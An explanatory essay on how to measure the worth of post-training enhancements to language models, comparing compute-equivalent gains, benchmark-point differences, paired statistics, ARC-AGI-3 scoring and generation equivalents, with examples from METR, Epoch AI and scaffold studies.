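# Measuring what an AI enhancement is worth without compute multipliers

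## Enhancements and the compute multiplier

Developers produce a large language model in one long, expensive training run, during which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. After the run ends, the developer or anyone else with access can improve the model further by connecting it to a calculator, rewording its instructions, training it a little more on selected examples, or having it attempt a problem fifty times and keep the most common answer. A technique that improves a model after its main training run is called a post-training enhancement, or enhancement for short. The base model is the model without the enhancement. Some authors reserve that term for a model straight out of its main run, but an enhancement can start from any model, including one that already has several earlier enhancements.

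Researchers measure the effect of an enhancement with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Much the same techniques are called elicitation when the aim is to bring out the best performance a model can already reach, as when a tester wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack. In both cases, someone has to measure how much the technique added. This matters for safety because a model that looks harmless at release may be much more capable a year later with better tools.

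*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts enhancements into five kinds, including tools, prompting and scaffolding. Tool enhancements connect a model to other software. Toolformer, for instance, is a small language model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrower set of examples. Prompting changes only the model's input text. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user supplies a few worked examples, and the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and determines when it stops. AutoGPT, a scaffold popular in spring 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, store them in a memory and work through them in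 a loop.

The two remaining kinds are solution choice and data enhancements. In solution choice, the model generates many candidate answers and some procedure picks one. For example, researchers at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each school maths problem and fine-tuned a second copy, the verifier, to rate them. Data enhancements improve the material for fine-tuning. Minerva's developers, for instance, trained it on scientific papers and kept the formulas, which standard cleaning often removes. The kinds overlap, since a scaffold often generates several candidate solutions too.

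### The compute-equivalent gain

Different enhancements help on different tasks, which makes them awkward to compare. It is hard to say whether a 10% improvement on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, is worth more than a 10% improvement on a multiple-choice knowledge test, or than a 10% fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Davidson and colleagues wanted one currency for all of these. They chose training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into the main training run, because earlier research had found it to be a good proxy for general capability. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the unenhanced model to match the enhanced one. It takes four steps:

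1. Take a model with training compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute at which an unenhanced model would reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C'/C.

The procedure assumes efficient training, so C is the least compute needed to reach the score p. In the paper's toy example, an enhancement raises a model's score as much as using five times the training compute would, so the CEG is 5.

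The third step is the hard one. One of the paper's real cases concerns verifiers for maths problems: instead of learning only whether a final answer was right, the verifier learned from human judgements of every reasoning step. This added about 8 percentage points. To price those points, Davidson and colleagues used two models without the new feedback, one with roughly 200 times the training compute of the other, which scored 72% and 52%. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

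CEG = r^(g/d),

where r is the ratio of compute between the two unenhanced models, d the gap between their scores and g the gain from the enhancement. Here that is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the enhancements in the survey came out above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the compute of the original run. That was the headline in December 2023, and it belongs to its time. The techniques are those of 2020 to 2023, on models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model of 2022. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which adds enhancements to an estimate of the growth in effective compute, notes that nearly all of them date from 2022 and 2023. The number also lost some of its hedging as it travelled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the gain as approximately that of 5 times the resources, where the original had more than 5 for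 most enhancements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the usual range at 5 to 30 and classes the whole exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, and it took part in the 2023 study.)

### What the number depends on

Davidson and colleagues used scores from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. Many of their values are only lower bounds because they usually found a small enhanced model that beat a large unenhanced one, which shows that C' is greater than the large model's compute but not by how much. The maths verifier has a CEG of "more than 26" because a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a verifier outscored one with 175 billion parameters and no verifier, and the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute.

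Such a bound depends heavily on which model sizes existed. PaLM came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so moving up to the largest version multiplies training compute by about 9 (540/62) or 67 (540/8). Both numbers appear in the survey, for chain-of-thought prompting and for Minerva's data. A ranking of enhancements by such bounds therefore partly reflects the gaps between model sizes in Google's and OpenAI's old line-ups.

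The CEG also depends on how well the family of models was trained. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which makes any enhancement measured against it look better than it is. Davidson and colleagues checked this by making a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, using models they thought were better trained. On seven datasets the CEG was between 1.2 and 2, compared with 9 or more from PaLM. Some of the drop comes from the tasks, which involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation. On an eighth dataset, the algebra benchmark AQuA, the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, yet the CEG was 0.05, a value that would normally mean the prompt did harm. This happened because the larger model scored below the smaller one without the prompt, so the fitted line sloped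 the wrong way.

This goes wrong easily because the gap d is in the denominator of the exponent in the formula above. If the 200-fold increase in compute had added 10 points instead of 20 in the verifier case, the CEG would have jumped from about 8 to about 69, even though the verifier's effect was the same. A very high CEG can therefore mean that the enhancement is very good or that compute hardly helps on that benchmark. Straight-line fits for Minerva gave CEGs on MATH of 1,700 for fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 with majority voting added, and Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausible. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also points out that a large enough CEG refers to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to train on.

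Sometimes C' does not exist. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run code, however much compute went into it, so a scaffold that makes these things possible has no compute equivalent. For other scaffolds, there is too little data to estimate the CEG. Tree of Thoughts has a model propose several next steps in a problem, rate them and search through the branches. It clearly beat simpler methods on three new tasks, including a number puzzle and small crosswords, but the survey lists its CEG as "not enough data".

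The literature defines the multiplier in two ways, which agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute an unenhanced model would need to catch up. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* instead describes the compute saved at a fixed score, so a CEG of 2 means the same result for half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies training methods rather than enhancements, makes the CEG a function of compute, f(C), so any single multiplier is its value at one chosen amount of compute. In its comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network, the gain was 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at thirty times that. Chain-of-thought prompting also tends to help larger models more, so there is no reason to expect its multiplier to stay constant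 either.

Even a correct CEG is easy to overinterpret. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator improves its arithmetic. Toolformer beat a model with 20 times its compute on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, but showed no significant gain in translation, even though it could call a translation tool. A CEG of 5 on one benchmark is therefore worth much less than five times the training compute. Researchers also choose which benchmarks to report, and have some incentive to choose those that show large gains.

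### Training compute of closed models

All of this assumes that someone knows C, but for the models people most want to measure, usually only the developer does. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute. The 2026 chapter adds that outsiders can estimate compute independently, so what matters is how accurate those estimates are.

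Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, and a version that runs to about mid-2025 has 33. A few closed models have fairly solid estimates, such as xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 has a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, within a probable range that spans a factor of four. GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no figure. For several others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores. A CEG based on such an estimate is circular, because the compute used to value benchmark scores was itself inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than the value of chain-of-thought prompting in the second estimate above.

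Epoch's own attempt to apply the CEG to reasoning models, in August 2025, ran into these limits. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 have had additional training in working through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch fitted a curve of score against compute to OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to equal o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Epoch had no compute estimates for Gemini, and too few Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models to fit a curve. For Claude, it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and its estimate ranged from 1 to 100 times. Epoch calls the estimates highly uncertain but maintains that they show a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks. That seems right, but a range of 1 to 100 is too wide to show which of two enhancements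 is better.

Compute has also become a poorer guide to capability from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 also took about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which was released a month earlier and performed similarly. Epoch AI notes that a naive comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4 implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12 a year, or roughly 240 million.

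Eli and Joel, two researchers who tried to extend the 2023 survey for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments. They also wanted to measure dangerous capabilities directly on relevant benchmarks rather than through compute.

### Four questions for any measure

Without compute as the unit, an enhancement's worth has to be measured in scores, model releases, task lengths or money. The same four questions apply to each of these measures and to the CEG.

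One issue is which baseline an enhancement is compared with. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues discuss, a small model learned to program from solutions that a larger model had written. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when the solutions were unfiltered, and to 38.2% when a Python interpreter had first removed the wrong ones. The interpreter therefore contributed 16.7 points of the 30.7-point total gain. Scaffolds raise the same issue. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds that stronger models had built for it and found a large improvement over no scaffold. But a scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself already added 0.17 to 0.22, so the gain attributed to the stronger builder depends on whether the baseline is no scaffold or the self-built one.

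An enhancement's value may also differ between benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long reasoning budget had a CEG four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning.

The CEG leaves out cost, so two enhancements with the same gain can differ greatly in what they cost to use. Davidson and colleagues had to list fine-tuning and running costs in separate columns, and the extra cost per answer ranged from nothing to a hundredfold or more. Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer.

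Finally, an enhancement's measured value may not stay valid as models change. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's explanations cannot improve the strongest model, because there is no stronger one to learn from. Other enhancements may become part of the model. OpenAI trained o1 to produce long chains of thought unprompted, so the chain-of-thought prompt that was worth a factor of 9 to PaLM presumably adds much less to o1.

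## Benchmark-point differences

The compute-equivalent gain starts from two benchmark scores, one with the enhancement and one without, and most of its difficulties arise when researchers convert the difference into compute. They can also skip the conversion and report the difference itself, though there is more than one way to do that. If p is the base model's success rate and p* is the success rate with the enhancement, the usual measures are:

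- the gain in percentage points (points), p* − p
- the error reduction, (p* − p)/(1 − p), which is the share of the base model's failures that the enhancement removes
- the log-odds gain, ln(p*/(1 − p*)) − ln(p/(1 − p)), where the odds p/(1 − p) are the number of successes per failure

Suppose one enhancement raises a model's score from 50% to 60% and another raises a model's score from 90% to 95%. The first gain is twice as large in points, but the second is larger on both of the other scales. The table also shows a one-point gain at each end of the range.

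| Score without → with | Points | Error reduction | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | 1 | 1% | 0.70 |
| 50% → 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% → 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 98% → 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |

### What each scale assumes

A difference in points counts each additional solved task equally, whether the model already solved 5% of the others or 95%. That suits someone with a steady supply of tasks like those in the benchmark, for whom 10 points means 10 more finished tasks in every hundred. It works less well for comparing techniques, because a model that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 points however good the enhancement is. This ceiling effect is common. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists the best scores on several benchmarks at release and by early 2025. On MATH they rose from 6.2% to 94.8%, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge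 test, from 48.9% to 92.3%. An enhancement that added 10 points to the first models tested on MATH could add at most 5.2 points to the best model of early 2025.

Error reduction assumes that halving the failures is worth the same from any starting point, which suits a user who has to find and repair each failure. At low scores it barely reflects large relative gains, since going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of solved tasks but removes only about 1% of the failures. It is also asymmetric, because an enhancement that takes a model from 90% to 95% cuts failures by 50%, while removing it raises them by 100%.

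The log-odds gain is based on the assumption that a model with ability a succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). If every task in the benchmark has the same difficulty, the log-odds of the score equal a − b, so the log-odds gain equals the rise in ability, wherever the model started. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so this equality fails. Suppose an enhancement raises a model's ability from 0 to 1. If all the tasks have difficulty 0, the score rises from 50% to 73%, a log-odds gain of 1. If half the tasks have difficulty −4 and half have difficulty 4, the score rises only from 50% to 52%, a log-odds gain of 0.08. Log-odds are also undefined at 0% and 100%, and near either end a single task can change them a lot.

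Mislabelled tasks distort some scales more than others. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* gives examples of questions whose official answer is wrong. If 4% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score 96%. A rise from 90% to 95% then removes five of the six points of avoidable failure, so the true error reduction is 83% rather than 50%. On the valid tasks alone, the log-odds gain is 1.85 instead of 0.75, while the gain in points is 5.2 instead of 5. Points are the least distorted of the three here because they don't depend on how few failures remain.

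### The scoring rule

A score also depends on the rule for scoring an attempt. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold for coding agents, both running the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The plain version showed the model everything that had happened so far and stopped when the record no longer fitted in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The enhanced version shortened old tool results once the window was half full, intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command, and guarded against a few predictable command errors. Lewis ran both on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Each task has target tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it.

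One scoring rule gives each task the share of its target tests that pass. Under this rule, the mean score rose from 28% to 49%, a gain of 21 points. The other rule counts a task only if the benchmark accepts the repair as complete. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72, or from 25% to 43% of tasks, a gain of 17 points.

On this benchmark the two rules agree fairly well. They disagree on FeatureBench, a harder set of coding tasks, where the mean share rose from 10.5% to 19.6% but complete solutions rose only from 2 to 3 out of 183. The enhancement was worth 9 points by mean share and half a point by complete solutions. This is a floor effect, because most of the tasks are so hard that real progress on them rarely produces a complete solution. Log-odds don't help, because the one extra solution raises the log-odds by 0.41, about the same as going from 50% to 60%.

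The SWE-bench result also comes from runs with tight limits, a context window of 20,480 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and 480 seconds per attempt. With a window of 43,008 tokens, the enhanced scaffold raised the number of complete solutions from 76 to 87. With 262,144 tokens, the number went from 102 to 101. The same change of scaffold was worth 17 points, 6.5 points or nothing, depending on how much the model could read at once. The plain scaffold with the middle window solved slightly more tasks than the enhanced scaffold with the smallest one, so a developer who could double the window would have gained about as much from that as from improving the scaffold. Lewis cautions that the three experiments ran one after another with some changes in between, so window size may not explain the whole trend.

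Much of the gain in the tight window comes from letting the model keep working. The enhanced runs took 6,517 turns in total and the plain runs took 3,280, because the plain scaffold often ran out of room in the window and stopped. A gain in benchmark points doesn't measure that extra work.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 score counts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that give the player no instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores aren't success rates, so the 37-point difference doesn't mean that the second scaffold let the model solve another 37% of the games.

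*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines the score differently. Each game is a sequence of levels. A completed level scores (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a typical successful human tester needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation limits the credit for beating the human, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the fifth has five times the weight of the first. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

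An AI that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions therefore scores 25%. One that plays three levels as efficiently as the human and never finishes the fourth scores 40%. The totals alone do not show whether the 37-point difference between Astra's two results comes from finishing more levels, using fewer actions on the same levels, or both.

ARC Prize calls the two scaffolds its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. When both scaffolds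 use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 points at "max" and about 80 at "low".

A smaller version of this had appeared in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features took an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. "Tripled" is correct, but because the score squares efficiency, an AI that finished every level both times would triple its score by using about 40% fewer actions. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later pointed the same way.

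People can easily leave out the scaffold when they repeat these scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard scaffold. With the Standard scaffold for both models, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

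### Scores of a model and a scaffold together

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that a score always depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is so because the model's next action depends on what the scaffold shows it and how the scaffold carries out its commands. They also claim that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with the same scaffold, but one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code.

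Liu and Han (2026) disagree with the stronger claim in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They note that almost all the large published scaffold effects come from single runs, and that nobody had checked whether changing the scaffold moves a score more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model one command-line tool) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could bound eight of the twelve scaffold differences within 5 points.

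Liu and Han did find exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. They also cite a study on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which the scaffold's effect depended on the model.

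The large effects and the small ones can both be real, because a weakness in a scaffold lowers the score only when it stops the model from solving tasks it could otherwise solve. In Lewis's experiment, the plain scaffold often ran out of room in a very small context window, and the Standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 discards the model's earlier reasoning. Fixing either weakness raised the score by many points. In Liu and Han's comparison, mini-SWE-agent also stops when the context window is full, which ended 11 of 45 attempts in one run with Qwen3.8-27B. But most of those attempts were on tasks that the other two scaffolds also failed, so fixing this would probably have gained little.

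A scaffold can also help on one task but not on another in the same benchmark. ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. Averaging the two results gives a gain of about 49 points, which neither game showed.

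### Chance and paired comparison

Even with the model, scaffold and scoring rule fixed, part of any measured gain is due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is then √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p on n tasks, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The squared standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their squared standard errors.

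Enhancement studies can do better, because they usually run the base model and the enhanced model on the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are hard for both, and these cancel out. What remains are the b tasks that only the enhanced model solves and the c tasks that only the base model solves. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

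In Lewis's main experiment, b was 34, c was 5 and n was 169, which gives a gain of 17.2 points with a 95% interval of about 10.4 to 23.9. Treating the two scores as separate samples instead of paired ones would widen the interval to about 7 to 27. Pairing only requires keeping the result for each task, and Miller recommends it wherever practicable.

Lewis used a bootstrap instead of this formula. A bootstrap draws 169 tasks at random from the original 169, with repeats allowed, keeps both results for each task drawn, and computes the gain. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. Lewis got 10.7 to 23.7, almost the same interval as the formula gives. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages like this one. Bootstrapping is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as an error reduction or a ratio of costs.

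Neither method is reliable if the tasks come in groups. Miller found that standard errors could be more than three times too small on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Coding benchmarks have a similar problem because many tasks come from the same software project. Lewis averaged the results within each project and tested only the direction of the change. After correction for multiple tests, the rise in complete solutions on SWE-bench Verified was no longer statistically significant, but the rise in the share of target tests passed was significant. The test is crude and uses few data points, but it is a reason to trust the 17 points less than the interval suggests.

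Repeating a run can also change the conclusion. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, no two scaffolds differed by more than 0.2 points. When they repeated the run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. With both runs combined, the lead shrank to 1.8 points and was not significant.

Small benchmarks make this worse. Liu and Han calculate that a paired test on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points. The interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18, and the intervals for the others clearly included zero. Many published gains from enhancements are no larger than these differences.

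### Benchmarks that separate current models

A statistically significant gain can still be biased by how people choose benchmarks. A task separates two models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) sets out formally, and developers want benchmarks that separate current models. In the earlier example, raising ability by 1 added 23 points when every task was at the model's level and 2 points when the tasks were very easy or very hard. A benchmark full of tasks at current models' level therefore shows large gains for modest improvements.

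The stretching can be considerable. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) introduces a benchmark designed to distinguish between small models that handle both images and text. Seventeen models that span about 18 points on three older benchmarks span about 60 on the new one. Dropping uninformative tasks has a similar effect. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), 148 of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation did not distinguish between any of the twelve models, because either all of them or none of them answered correctly. Without those questions, the gap between any two models would be 1.57 times as large, so a 5-point gap would become nearly 8 points without any change in the models.

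Keeping only the tasks that a model failed is worse. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the designers keep only the 100 or so that it failed. If they run the same model again, it will solve about half of them, a gain of 50 points over the first run without any enhancement. Many questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, were filtered this way using a version of GPT-3. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that related GPT-3 models do significantly better on the questions that didn't go through the filter. Rerunning the base model removes the false gain, but the filtered questions are still ones on which that model is unusually weak.

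*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a LessWrong blog post, concludes that most benchmark scores can rank models loosely but cannot measure the distances between them, because the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Its author says the post is not carefully vetted, but the examples above support its argument.

### The case for points

The objection in that post applies to reading points as units of progress, not to reading them as a count of tasks. The count has practical advantages over the CEG. It needs no theory of how models improve, no estimate of training compute, no prices and no second model for reference. Anyone with the results for each task can recompute it and check the interval, even for closed models, as long as outsiders can run them.

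If a report says that an enhancement raised a score from 90% to 95%, a reader can work out the error reduction and the log-odds gain, but "halves errors" alone could describe a rise from 50% to 75% or from 99% to 99.5%. So a report should give both scores, the number of tasks, and the number of tasks that only one side solved. It also has to state the model, the scaffold, the scoring rule and the size of the context window, since each of these changed the result in the experiments above. It should include the time limit too, because a longer one might let more attempts finish.

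Points alone still don't show how large a gain is. A ten-point gain is large on a benchmark where the last two model releases differ by two points, but small on one where they differ by thirty.

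## Equivalents in model generations and months of progress

One remedy is to divide the gain by the gap between two models that people already know. With p and p* as before, and q the score of a named later or larger model on the same tasks, the generation equivalent is

(p* − p)/(q − p).

If a scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and the developer's next model scores 70% without it, the scaffold is worth half a generation. If the next model instead scores 52%, the same scaffold is worth five generations.

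The measure needs no estimate of training compute, and it avoids one of the problems with points. Dropping uninformative questions increases the enhancement's gain and the gap between the reference models by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio can still be distorted if the choice of tasks favours one side, for example if the designers kept only the questions that the base model failed.

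### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, published an early experiment of this kind in March 2024. It had proposed that anyone testing a model for dangerous capabilities add a safety margin for later enhancements, whether by the developer or by someone who has stolen the model. METR ran the experiment to get a rough idea of how much a modest further effort could improve a model.

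The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families. Three families of questions made up over half the weight: 50 hard science questions from GPQA, 49 tasks from the GAIA benchmark for general assistants, and 38 estimation problems. The other families had practical tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or keeping a program running while a second program tried to shut it down. METR ran each task in the small families three times. It had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents.

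METR then built four scaffolds, which roughly followed the development of its own scaffolding over the previous year:

- The first had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code.
- The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- The third added tools for web browsing, file editing, images and structured reasoning.
- The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a fine-tuned copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

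Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed. The agents' success rates had levelled off by that limit, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the comparison.

GPT-4 straight out of its main training run solved 5% of the tasks (±2) with the simplest scaffold, even after METR added worked examples to the prompt. With the same scaffold, the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6). OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, therefore added about 26 points (calculated before rounding). METR's three further scaffolds together raised the June 2023 version's score from 30% to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant.

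METR ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with its best scaffold and found a gap between them comparable to the 26 points from OpenAI's post-training. Neither model is newer than the one METR was improving, so the denominator here is the gap between them instead of q − p. OpenAI's post-training was worth about one step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's scaffold work was worth about 8/26, or 0.3 of a step.

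The 0.3 is much less certain than it looks. If the errors in the 30% and the 38% are independent, the gain lies between about 0 and 16 points, or 0 and 0.6 of a step. This range ignores the error in the step itself. The result also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. A step of 26 points up to 38% implies that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 12%. In log-odds, the scaffold work is worth 0.24 of a step. The post-training is worth 1.4 steps, because going from 5% to 30% is a much larger proportional change in odds than going from 12% to 38%.

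METR cautioned that its unit, the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, may be too large. Its staff had mostly worked on the GPT-4 agents and then applied the same techniques to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have done better with as much attention. In that case, METR's scaffold work is worth more "GPTs" than the experiment shows. If a better scaffold had taken GPT-3.5 Turbo to 20%, for example, the step would shrink to 18 points, and the 8 points gained from METR's scaffold work would be worth 0.44 of it. The post-training figure may instead be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4. A better prompt would have raised its 5% score and left less for OpenAI's post-training to add.

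METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for agent work. That was a reasonable reading of 2023 models and the techniques METR had tried, though METR did not have full access to the model and expected that plenty of improvement remained possible. The experiment also showed that a scaffold can reduce performance. With the same model, AutoGPT and another public scaffold did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest scaffold.

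### A small model with a scaffold against larger models

*AI4AI at Test-Time* reports a more recent comparison, with a much larger effect. Its four benchmarks test theory of mind, the ability to track what different people know, believe and want. A stronger "builder" model received 5% of the questions with their answers and wrote a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini. A human then ran the scaffold on all 3,900 questions.

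GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% on the four benchmarks without a scaffold. With one, it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs with different builders and coding tools, and the best run reached 91.2%. For comparison, two larger or stronger models were tested without scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1%.

With GPT-5.4 as the reference, the average scaffold is worth 2.1 times the step from GPT-5.4-mini to the larger model, and the best scaffold is worth 3.2 times that step. Even the scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself are worth 1.3 to 1.7 steps. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the reference, the average scaffold is worth almost exactly one step and the best 1.6. So a small model with a good scaffold can beat a much larger one on these tests. The number of "generations" gained depends on which larger model the researcher picks, and neither step is a generation in the ordinary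 sense, since GPT-5.4 is a larger model from the same family and Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from a different company.

The average also hides a lot of variation. Five of the builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the paper gives their scores separately for each benchmark. The last column is the generation equivalent with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the reference.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini with scaffold | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | Generation equivalent |
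|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | −39 |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 0.64 |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 0.85 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 0.47 |
| Average of the four | 48.8% | 75.0% | 76.1% | 0.96 |

On BigToM the two models score alike, so the denominator is nearly zero and happens to be negative. The result is −39, which looks like enormous harm even though the scaffold added 39 points. BigToM adds a large gain to the numerator and almost nothing to the denominator, so it also distorts the overall figure of 0.96, though this is harder to notice. Without BigToM, the generation equivalent is 0.63, meaning the scaffolds closed about two thirds of the gap on the benchmarks where there was a gap.

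Leading models often score alike, so the four benchmarks are not unusual. On SWE-bench Pro, the gain Zhang and colleagues report from Claude Code equals nearly two "generations" if one generation is the whole spread among the six leading models, and far more if it is the gap between two neighbours in the ranking. When the reference gap is about as large as its standard error, the ratio of the gain to that gap has no useful confidence interval, because a denominator near zero can produce any value, positive or negative.

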